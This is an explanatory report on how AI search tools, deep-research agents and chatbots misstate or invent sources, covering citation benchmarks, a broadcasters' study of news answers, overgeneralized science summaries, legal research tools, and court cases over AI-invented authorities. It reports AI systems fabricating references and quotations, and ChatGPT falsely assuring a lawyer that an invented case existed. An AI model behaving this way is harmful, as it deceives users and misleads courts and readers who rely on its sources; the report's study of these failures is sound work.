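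The 15.9% failure rate excludes citations that support only part of the claim. In the main results, 37.4% of citations gave full support and 46.7% gave partial support, though elsewhere the paper reports the partial share as 28.1%. If partial support counts as failure, the failure rate is between 44% and 63%. That range overlaps with Onweller's results, in which 23% to 61% of the leading models' citations failed.

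Jeong's rate also depends on the judge and the mix of models. A second LLM judge, from a different developer, rated 10.6% of the citations unsupported, and a preliminary check by people without medical training also found fewer unsupported citations than the first judge did. DeepSeek-V4 supplied 72% of the citations and had the lowest rate of the three models, 13.1%. Giving each model equal weight raises the average to 30%, but that figure depends heavily on GLM-5.1, which supplied only 97 of the judged citations.

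Jeong also had a language model write reference answers as background for the graders. Nearly all of the identifiers in them were real, but about 74% of the cited papers did not support the claims, which checking only whether the identifiers existed would have missed. Jeong therefore didn't use the answers as a standard of correct citation.

### Commercial products in August 2025

Onweller and Jeong tested agents they had set up themselves. In *DeepTRACE*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues tested products through their websites, as a member of the public would use them. They asked each product 303 questions and recorded the answers as of 27 August 2025.

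Their software splits an answer into statements and builds two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The first grid marks which sources the answer cites for each statement. For the second, an LLM judge reads the pages and marks which sources support each statement. Citation accuracy, which corresponds to citation precision, is the share of marks in the first grid that also appear in the second. In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations match, so its accuracy is 57%.

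A second measure, thoroughness, is the same four matches divided by all the marks in the support grid. The example has ten marks, so thoroughness is 40%. Thoroughness differs from citation recall when several sources support the same statement. If three sources each support a statement and the answer cites one, the statement counts as fully covered for recall but scores one out of three for thoroughness.

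| Company | Search engine: citation accuracy | Agent: citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 31.4% (GPT-5) | 79.1% (GPT-5) |
| You.com | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity | 49.0% | 58.0% |
| Microsoft | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Google | not tested | 50.3% |

Deep-research agents cited more accurately than search engines at three of the four companies that offer both, and the difference was very large at OpenAI. Some bad citations had the wrong source number. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues note that a search engine often listed a page that supported its claim but cited a different one. A reader could still find the evidence, but only by opening the other listed pages.

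The paper's abstract gives a range of 40% to 80%, which leaves out GPT-5's search mode, and its text gives Gemini's agent 40.3% where the table has 50.3%. There is a more serious problem with the finding that no listed source supported 97.5% of the relevant statements from Perplexity's agent. The table also reports what share of all statements were relevant to the question, and for three of its seven systems, the relevant share and the unsupported share add up to exactly 100%. Two separate measurements are unlikely to do that by chance, so some of these figures may be wrong. The citation accuracy scores don't show this pattern, but they depend on a judge whose verdicts correlated only moderately with people's (0.62, where 1 is perfect) in a sample of 100.

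Short answers can also make claims that their cited sources don't support. In the preprint of *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu et al., 2024), the prompt limited each answer to two or three sentences and required a web source for every medical fact. Even so, about 30% of statements were unsupported in the published version, as mentioned earlier. The length of agents' reports therefore can't be the only reason for unsupported claims.

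### The effect of more searching

Onweller and colleagues tested whether a model cites less accurately when it searches more. They limited the number of tool calls (single actions, such as running a search) that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could make, raising the limit in steps from 2 to 150. The table shows the share of citations that passed the factual check.

| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
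|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 46% | 43% | 38% | 36% | 37% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 74% | 69% | 61% | 62% | 59% | 58% |

At every setting, at least 92% of the links opened and led to a page on the right subject. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models still chose suitable sources but reported facts less accurately as the number of sources grew. They give the average drop in accuracy as about 42%, but this figure is in percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell by 62 points, or 79% of its starting accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 22 points, or 28%.

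The paper doesn't report how many citations each percentage is based on. A model that can make only two tool calls has few pages to cite, so the starting scores may be based on very few citations. Much of GPT-5.4's decline occurs at the two ends of the table. Between 10 and 100 calls, its score fell by only nine points. In the main test, which also required a minimum amount of searching, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than at any setting in the table except two calls.

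The scoring rules could also produce a decline even if the extra sources don't overload the model. More searching probably leads to longer reports, with more sentences that combine several pages and more uncited sentences before each citation. Both would lower the score under the rules that Onweller and colleagues used. A fairer test of overload would add sources while keeping the report the same length.

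*DeepTRACE* provides weak support for the overload explanation. It tested two You.com agents. One listed an average of 57 sources per report and had a citation accuracy of 72.3%, while the other, ARI, listed 199 and had an accuracy of 39.3%. But the pattern doesn't hold across companies. Microsoft's agent listed fewer than four sources and was less accurate than OpenAI's, which listed 18. It seems likely that more searching can reduce accuracy, but much less certain that it reduces it by anything like 42 points.

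### Why the benchmarks disagree

The same product can do well in one test and badly in another. According to Rao and colleagues, citation accuracy on *DeepResearch Bench* ranged from 78% for OpenAI's agent to 94% for Claude with search. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (December 2025), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues at the phone maker OPPO reused *DeepResearch Bench*'s tasks and citation measure in a new benchmark called FINDER. OpenAI's agent scored 66%, Google's 57% and Perplexity's 5%.

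FINDER differs from the original mainly in its instructions, which seven specialists expanded from short questions into detailed briefs that set the report's length, scope and format. Zhang and colleagues think the harder briefs explain why most systems cited less accurately. That is plausible for a fall from 78% to 66%, but the 5% for Perplexity's agent is hard to believe, since Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had measured 58% a few months earlier. Perhaps the software failed to match the agent's references to its sentences.

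Benchmarks also treat dead links differently. *DeepResearch Bench* measures accuracy on the assumption that the cited pages can be opened, as Rao and colleagues point out. They found that 10.1% of the links from OpenAI's agent were dead. If the 78% applies only to working links, about 70% of all its links led to a supporting page. That share was probably a little higher when the agent cited the pages, since some may have disappeared afterward. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out the roughly 15% of pages their software couldn't read, while Onweller and colleagues would have counted those pages as failures.

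Paywalls make this choice important for scientific subjects. In August 2026, *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* reported a test in which seven deep-research agents looked for measurements of how a heart-muscle protein binds calcium. Of the real papers they cited, 37% were not freely accessible. Dropping such papers from a benchmark would leave more than a third of the real papers in this test unchecked, while counting them as failures would penalize an agent for citing the right journal article instead of a free web page about it.

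Other benchmarks use similar names for quite different measures. *DRACO*, which the AI search company Perplexity published in February 2026, includes a score for "citation quality". Specialists wrote criteria for each of its 100 tasks, and an average of five criteria per task concern citing primary sources. A report can lose points for omitting an important source even if all its citations are sound, so the best system's citation quality score of only 65%, reported by Rao and colleagues, doesn't mean that 35% of its citations were bad.

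Perplexity's own agent came first overall in *DRACO* with 70.5%, ahead of Google's at 59.0% and the o3 version of OpenAI's at 52.1%. Perplexity had an interest in that result, though parts of the design worked against its agent. Perplexity drew the tasks from requests that had left its users dissatisfied, and specialists had to revise a task's criteria whenever its agent scored above 90%. The ranking stayed the same with two other LLM judges, but the scores changed.

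A score can also be low because a system hardly cites at all. *DREAM*, another benchmark from February 2026, gives two open-source agents 4.8 and 1.0 out of 100 for "citation integrity", mainly because they rarely connected a claim to any source. One of them, built on Claude Opus 4.6, scored highest for factual accuracy and writing among the three agents tested. Its near-zero citation score means that a reader can't trace its claims, but it doesn't mean that its citations are false.

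These differences make it risky to combine the percentages into one error rate or to infer a trend from one benchmark to the next. *DRBench Pro* (November 2026) makes the same point about settings, model versions and definitions. The safest conclusion, because it holds across methods, is that citations more often point to existing pages that don't fully support the claim than to pages that never existed.

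### Invented content and missing sources

Zhang and colleagues also collected about 1,000 agents' reports, had five language models describe what went wrong in them, and worked with specialists to sort the failures into 14 types. The most common type, at 18.95% of all failures, was "strategic content fabrication", in which an agent adds professional-sounding terms, methods or references that nothing supports. The share of reports containing fabrications could be different, since one report can have many failures. The category also covers much more than references.

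Zhang and colleagues' coders sorted failures by what the agents had done, which doesn't show why an agent produced a passage. The study therefore can't establish that agents fabricate to create an illusion of rigor, as Zhang and colleagues write, or that they intend to deceive, as the word "strategic" suggests. In the same study, fabrication tended to occur together with failure to find enough information, the second most common type of failure at 16.3%. A simpler explanation is that an agent that has found too little may fill the gap with something plausible, whether or not its training rewarded an appearance of rigor.

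A report can also mislead by leaving out relevant sources, which no check of its citations will reveal. In the test on the heart-muscle protein, each agent could name up to 20 research articles published before 2005, and researchers compared the results with a list compiled by experts. Even the best agent missed about half the papers on the list.

### Models of late 2026

Most of the models in these tests had successors by the end of 2026. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (November 2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The experimenters asked the models whether anyone had already studied each of 120 research questions, then recorded how closely the cited papers addressed the question according to each answer. A model that overstates the match misrepresents a real source, and might lead a researcher to abandon a new idea in the belief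 that someone has already studied it.

Even with live web search, the newest models still made wrong claims of this kind. In a separate step, the systems checked their own claims. Excluding GPT-6 Astra's answers, they rejected 25 of 28 wrong claims from one set of questions answered with live search. An error rate can't be calculated from these 28 claims because they include only wrong ones, and the checks measure agreement among models, not with human experts. But the results suggest that these systems can often recognize a misrepresented source when checking is their only task, even if they have just misrepresented it themselves.

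## How do AI summaries misstate sources that exist?

AI summaries sometimes reword quotations or report the opposite of what a source found. Support rates, like those for deep-research agents, measure how often citations fail but don't show how the text differs from the source. Many examples from news come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists checked answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity against the sources cited.

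### From altered quotations to reversed findings

The BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as saying that her members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000". In the BBC article it cited, she said they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts of up to £8,000". The meaning is much the same, but the words in quotation marks aren't hers. The answer also included two quotations that the BBC couldn't find anywhere.

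In an answer about Turkey, Perplexity misquoted the European Parliament in a way that changed the meaning. The Parliament had stated that the criteria for EU membership "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity quoted it as saying that they "remain unmet".

A summary can also mislead by dropping a qualification. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024, or about 11%. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. The source contains both 25 and 219, so a reader who only looked for those numbers would miss the error.

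AI summaries often turn a narrow finding into a general one. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, describe a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people. The trial concluded that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. A summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary leaves out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and adds a safety claim that isn't in the trial's conclusion.

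Other answers credit a claim to the wrong source. Gemini attributed a statement about climate change and the Los Angeles fires to the Canadian broadcaster CBC but linked to an article from the American broadcaster NPR. None of the five links in the answer led to CBC. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the article it cited correctly attributed those words to his economy minister.

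AI summaries can also present opinions as facts. Copilot's answer to Czech Radio stated that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. This was the opinion of a politician, Alexandr Vondra, in the interview Copilot used as its source.

In the worst cases, the source contradicts the claim. ChatGPT wrote that the EU had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, citing a Swiss article that described the EU as reluctant to criticize Hungary.

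### The public broadcasters' study

In the EBU and BBC study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, each put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants in May and June 2025. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any opinions the assistant added. In the accompanying toolkit, the EBU and BBC describe a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user.

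By that standard, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the share of answers with sourcing issues falls from 31% to about 18%. All four assistants had significant accuracy issues at similar rates, in 18% to 22% of answers, but Gemini was worse at crediting its sources. It gave no link to any specific article or page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify, typically by naming a broadcaster and then linking to another outlet or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers.

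The 31% includes answers with no source at all, so it is not a rate of misrepresented sources. Among answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% introduced significant inaccuracies into it, which is a closer measure. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations. The rate ranged from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of Gemini's result. Each question began by asking Gemini to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have complied only by mentioning the broadcaster's name, which could explain the false credits. Asking the same questions without the request would help to test this.

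The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for citations that give an impression of thorough research but don't support the claims. The term doesn't explain why the models produce such citations.

The exact percentages depend partly on who rated the answers. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the participating organizations, which may reflect both the language of the questions and how strict the journalists were. The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, since they believe AI assistants draw readers away from news sites and damage their reputations. Neither problem is likely to explain the gap between Gemini and the other assistants.

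In a similar test the BBC ran in December 2024, 51% of answers had a significant issue, compared with 37% in the BBC's part of the 2025 study. The comparison is rough. The later questions were less likely to concern fast-moving news, which assistants handle badly, but the BBC also switched from paid to free versions of three of the assistants.

No one seems to have repeated the study behind the 2025 figures by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave them. Those figures describe much older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

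### Overgeneralized science

The assistants in the news study had to find sources as well as report their contents. Peters and Chin-Yee tested summarizing alone by giving models the text. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them based on 200 abstracts from leading journals and 600 on full medical articles. The older models dated from 2023 and early 2024, and the researchers tested the newer ones in March 2025.

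They counted a text as generalized if it contained at least one of three kinds of conclusion: a statement about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), a result in the present tense, or a recommendation. They then compared each summary with its original. The table shows the share of summaries with a generalized conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts. Only 20% of the original abstracts contained one. The three columns are for a plain request to summarize, a request to work step by step, and a request to avoid inaccuracies.

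| Model | Plain | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made summaries more general for every model in the table except Claude. Across all the abstracts, the request nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who are told not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop, but they did not test that explanation. Another possible explanation is that the request led to longer summaries. A summary counts as generalized if it contains even one generalized sentence, and a longer summary has more chances to include one.

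The paper reports that Llama 3.3 was 39 times more likely than the original abstracts to generalize. That figure is an odds ratio, which grows very large when a share approaches 100%. The increase is still very large in the table, where Llama's 89% is about four and a half times the abstracts' 20%.

More seriously, the measure depends heavily on tense. According to one original abstract, coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them, which counted as an overgeneralization. In all eight sets of results for the older models, the number of overgeneralized summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense. Many summaries also turned statements about particular patients into statements about whole categories, but few readers would be misled by a change of tense alone.

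The counts therefore include both harmless rewording and serious distortion. For example, one abstract reported that a vein operation for patients with severely blocked leg arteries was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully. DeepSeek called the operation "safe and effective", although surgeons being able to perform it doesn't show that it works.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of 100 medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new research for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. Part of that gap may reflect style, since leading medical journals commonly prefer the past tense. The experts were also writing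 for other experts, and press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have generalized more.

The paper offers two explanations for the models' tendency to overgeneralize. Human graders may prefer confident, widely applicable answers, so preference training would favor them. Models may also have learned the habit from scientific articles, which often generalize beyond their evidence. The study didn't examine training, so its results can't show which explanation is right. Claude 2 had also gone through post-training, but its summaries were no more general than the abstracts, so post-training doesn't always cause overgeneralization.

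Claude's advantage shrank in later versions. With the plain request, 40% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries of medical abstracts were generalized, compared with 41% of ChatGPT-4.5's. The paper nevertheless groups Claude 3.7 with the faithful models because its difference from the originals fell just short of statistical significance, while ChatGPT-4.5's just reached it.

### Real cases, wrong law

Commercial legal research tools search databases of real cases and statutes before they answer, and LexisNexis advertised its linked citations as "hallucination-free". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three such tools in spring 2024 with 202 questions they had registered publicly in advance, and marked the answers by hand.

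"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" calls an answer misgrounded if it is correct but cites a source that doesn't support it. Its example is the statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. If an answer misreads its source and gets the law wrong, the paper classes it as incorrect instead. It counts both kinds of answer as hallucinations, so its hallucination rates of 17% to 33% include all wrong answers as well as correct answers that cite the wrong authority.

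Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI both had hallucination rates at the low end, about 17%, but Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of questions, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to answer, didn't address the question or cited nothing for its main claims. Excluding incomplete answers raises the hallucination rate to about 21% for Lexis+ AI and 45% for Ask Practical Law AI. The rate for Westlaw's tool rises from 33% to 44%.

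Several answers stated the opposite of what a court had decided. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money, though the Court had held the opposite. In another answer, the tool presented a company's announcement about its customers' rights, which a court had described, as that court's ruling.

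When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. Magesh and colleagues point out that LexisNexis's claim about its linked citations was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. LexisNexis released a new version after the test, so these results may not apply to its current tool.

### Why readers miss these errors

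A reader who searches for a fabricated reference will usually find nothing, which is a warning. A search for a misrepresented source finds a real document with the right title and authors, which makes the summary look more reliable. To find the error, the reader has to read and understand the document and compare it with the claim. Magesh and colleagues note that in law the reader must also judge whether the source still has authority. For this reason, they consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases.

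Few people are likely to check AI answers against their sources. Journalists in the EBU and BBC study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. In separate BBC research, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately.

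The way a product displays its sources can make its answers harder to check. Perplexity listed nine VRT articles under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three of them. The others included a report on a mumps outbreak. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool hid citations to overruled cases while still repeating what those cases said. If so, a lawyer would have no citation to check for some of the claims most likely to be wrong.

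### How often people misstate sources

Readers who don't use an AI summary will often rely on one written by a person, who can also get the sources wrong, so AI error rates are more useful when compared with human ones. Medicine has the most relevant human figures. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) defines a quotation error as a reference that doesn't support the claim it is cited for, whether or not it is quoted word for word, which is the same fault as an unsupported citation.

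An earlier analysis of 28 studies, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), estimated a total error rate of 25.4% and a major error rate of 11.9%. A 2017 recalculation, *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, put the share of inaccurate claims lower, at 14.5%. Many earlier studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references, although one reference can support several claims. For example, if an article uses 100 references to support 165 claims and gets 24 of them wrong, there are 24 errors per 100 references, but only 14.5% of the claims are wrong.

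In Jeong's test of biomedical agents, about 16% of citations gave no support, which was not far above the 11.9% for major errors in journal articles, but at least 44% lacked full support, which was well above either human total. The comparison is rough because an LLM judge graded the agents, and the journal articles, unlike the agents' answers, had been peer reviewed and edited. Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison is fairer because people and models summarized the same articles and the researchers applied the same rules to both, but it measures only overgeneralization.

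The EBU and BBC study gives no comparable error rate for the broadcasters' own articles. It acknowledges that all news organizations make similar mistakes, but notes that they have procedures for correcting them.

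## What has happened when invented authorities reached the courts?

Few readers look up the sources behind an AI summary, but in a lawsuit the opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check them. Lawyers support their arguments with authorities, mainly statutes and earlier court decisions. If an authority turns out not to exist, the judge may question the lawyers under oath and publish their answers, so rulings contain unusually detailed accounts of how people come to rely on AI-written citations.

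### *Mata v. Avianca*

In the first widely known case, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (Castel, 2023), a passenger sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that deadline. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine.

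Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline for filing a lawsuit. It gave a general answer that supported that position but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up."

The filing cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number and a page reference that belonged to real cases. Its text starts with a claim over the death of George Varghese, then switches to Anish Varghese, who couldn't board an overbooked flight. When Schwartz asked whether the case was real, ChatGPT answered that it "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main US legal databases.

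In the conversation, ChatGPT cited no cases until Schwartz asked for some, which fits the view that models invent references because users ask for them. This doesn't rule out the other explanations, because a model that had learned to look well sourced would probably have answered his requests the same way.

Avianca's lawyers told the court in March 2023 that they couldn't find most of the cases. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and couldn't find it either. When Castel ordered copies of the decisions, Schwartz and his colleague Peter LoDuca submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written and didn't admit this until late May. Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He indicated that the outcome might have been quite different if they had told the truth when Avianca first raised the problem.

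### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025. He had found 129 around the end of May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

Charlotin finds cases for *AI Hallucination Cases* through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts details from rulings. He includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds, or implies, that someone relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation isn't normally enough, though he also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

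The most detailed breakdown comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, which downloaded the database on 12 October 2026. Of the 2,184 cases it then held, 1,492 (68%) were from the United States, partly because US court records are easier for Charlotin to get. Lee (2026) reported in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

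People representing themselves account for 885 of the US cases (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Most cases worldwide also involve people without a lawyer, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The number of US cases involving lawyers rose from 18 in 2023 and 2024 combined to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in 2026 by mid-October.

Courts often don't learn which tool produced the errors. Only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers name one, and about half of those name ChatGPT or another GPT model. A popular tool will appear more often even if it is no worse, so these counts don't show that ChatGPT invents more than its rivals. Roughly 30 to 40 entries name products sold to lawyers. In one, a lawyer admitted to a federal appeals court that he had used CoCounsel, an assistant from the company behind Westlaw.

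Charlotin also records whether each authority was invented, falsely quoted or misrepresented. For *Mata*, he lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Vaquill doesn't add up these labels across the database. A total would probably understate false quotations and misrepresentations, which are harder to spot than invented cases.

Some entries in the database record only a warning. Of the US entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record an order to pay more than one dollar. The median amount was $3,000, and the largest, about $110,000, came from an Oregon case. These amounts include both fines and the other side's legal fees.

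The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the last quarter when Robert wrote. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and he may be right, but the newest figures are likely to rise. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 counted for the quarter by then, so some of the additions must have been older decisions he had only just found. Late additions could shrink the decline of about 19% from the first quarter to the third.

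Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were that many cases, all things considered. When the total was 129, The Decoder called it the tip of the iceberg. The database can't show which view is right, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written citations or how many bad ones escaped notice. Estimating an error rate requires checking every answer in a test, as Magesh and colleagues did when they found that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

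### The English High Court's warning

The best-known English ruling on fabricated citations, *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), dealt with two cases. In the first, Frederick Ayinde took a London council to court for not housing him while it reviewed his application. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, cited five cases that didn't exist. The reference number she gave for one belonged to a dispute over a charity's business rates. She also wrote that a statute required the council to provide housing during a review, when it only allowed this.

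The council's solicitor couldn't find the cases and wrote twice to ask about them. Forey drafted a reply, which Ayinde's solicitors sent, dismissing the problem as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered Forey and the law centre that had hired her to pay the council £2,000 each.

Forey denied using AI for her research, though she later suggested that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realizing what they were. Dame Victoria Sharp and a second judge thought that Forey had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it, but the court never established that AI had written the citations. Either would be contempt of court, but the judges did not start contempt proceedings, partly because of her inexperience and doubts about her supervision. They referred her and the head of the law centre to their regulators.

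There was no such doubt in the second case, an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank. The claimant, Hamad Al-Haroun, had used public AI tools for some of his research, and his solicitor copied the results into a witness statement without checking them. The judge noticed the problem, and her assistant checked all 45 citations in the papers. Eighteen of the cases didn't exist. Many of the others were real but lacked the quoted passages or had nothing to do with the point. One invented decision was attributed to the judge reading the papers, which helped convince the court that the solicitor hadn't known the citations were false. The court referred him to his regulator too.

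Sharp also disagreed with a tax tribunal that had suggested telling AI tools not to answer when unsure. She doubted that this would reduce the risk much, and wrote that the critical safeguard was to check the output against an authoritative source. In Seifi and Seyfi's test, models invented 28% of their references despite an instruction to avoid fabrication, which supports her doubt. Her own judgment contains a small human error of a similar kind, giving the penalty in *Mata* as $5,000 for each of the two lawyers and for the firm, although Castel imposed one penalty on all three jointly.

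### Fake cases on both sides

Lawyers for both sides cited invented cases in *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, according to a June 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. Withers, himself a lawyer, was suing the city over unpaid legal fees. Judge Sharion Aycock couldn't find four of the cases cited in the city's filings or two of those cited in his. All four lawyers told her that they hadn't known about the fake cases in their own filings until she raised them, and nothing in her order indicates that either side had spotted the other's.

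Kathleen Wilson, who represented Withers, had used a drafting program called First Drafts. She claimed she hadn't known that AI could invent cases, but Aycock didn't believe her. Kathryn Williams, who represented the city, had used a research product that Aycock's order doesn't name. Williams first said the product covered the states where her firm usually worked, which didn't include Mississippi, then changed her account when Aycock questioned her. Her firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify the product's output.

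Aycock fined Wilson $2,500 and Williams $3,500 and barred both from her court's cases for two years. She fined their local co-counsel $1,000 each. Both had let their signatures go on filings they hadn't checked. She also removed all four lawyers from the case, which left both clients with 60 days to find new ones.

After Aycock's first order, Wilson's co-counsel checked every citation their side had filed since the case reached Mississippi. She found further misstatements of the law, including an invented quotation, and found one of the fake cases in another filing. Aycock's order had named only the two invented cases, so even when courts catch someone, they may list far fewer faults than there are. Two months after apologizing to Aycock, Wilson cited more nonexistent cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

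A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more forgiving toward local counsel. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the court discovered AI-generated authorities in a brief and found that three lawyers had broken professional rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility.

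### Real cases, invented quotations

Lawyers can get into the same trouble by misrepresenting real cases. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. In January 2026, the defendants told the court that the other side's brief attributed invented quotations and legal rules to real decisions. The next day, Richard Rollo, the lawyer who had signed the brief, filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

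Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool he was testing for the firm, to draft and condense arguments. Search tools tend to cite sources that exist, so one would expect errors of this kind, though Rollo may have supplied the cases himself and asked the tool only to shorten the wording. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500. She spared his firm because it had required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

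The same court had dealt with similar errors a year earlier, in *An v. Archblock*. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) found that a man representing himself had cited a decision about dismissing a lawsuit as authority on the exchange of evidence, which that decision never discusses. Skadden's *Robo-Counsel* (2025) recounts that the court also searched Westlaw for some of his quotations that looked invented, and found them in no state or federal case. A British trademark and patent office decision involved three such quotations. A lawyer at Doughty Street Chambers in London, discussing that decision, shares the concern of Magesh and colleagues that errors of this kind may be more dangerous than invented cases.

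Invented quotations are also easier to explain away. Brinsa reports that a US government lawyer who had filed some told the court, without mentioning AI, that he had submitted a draft by mistake. Justice Department investigators concluded that he had knowingly violated his duty to be candid with the court.

### Orders that judges withdrew

Judges' own staff have made the same mistake. In July 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors. Neals's opinion attributed quotations to decisions that didn't contain them, and Wingate's order named parties who had nothing to do with the case. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had gone out before their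 usual review.

An invented quotation can do more damage in a ruling than in a brief, because lawyers and other judges may cite a ruling as authority, while a brief is only an argument to the court. The lawyers in these two cases had an incentive to read the rulings closely and could ask for corrections.

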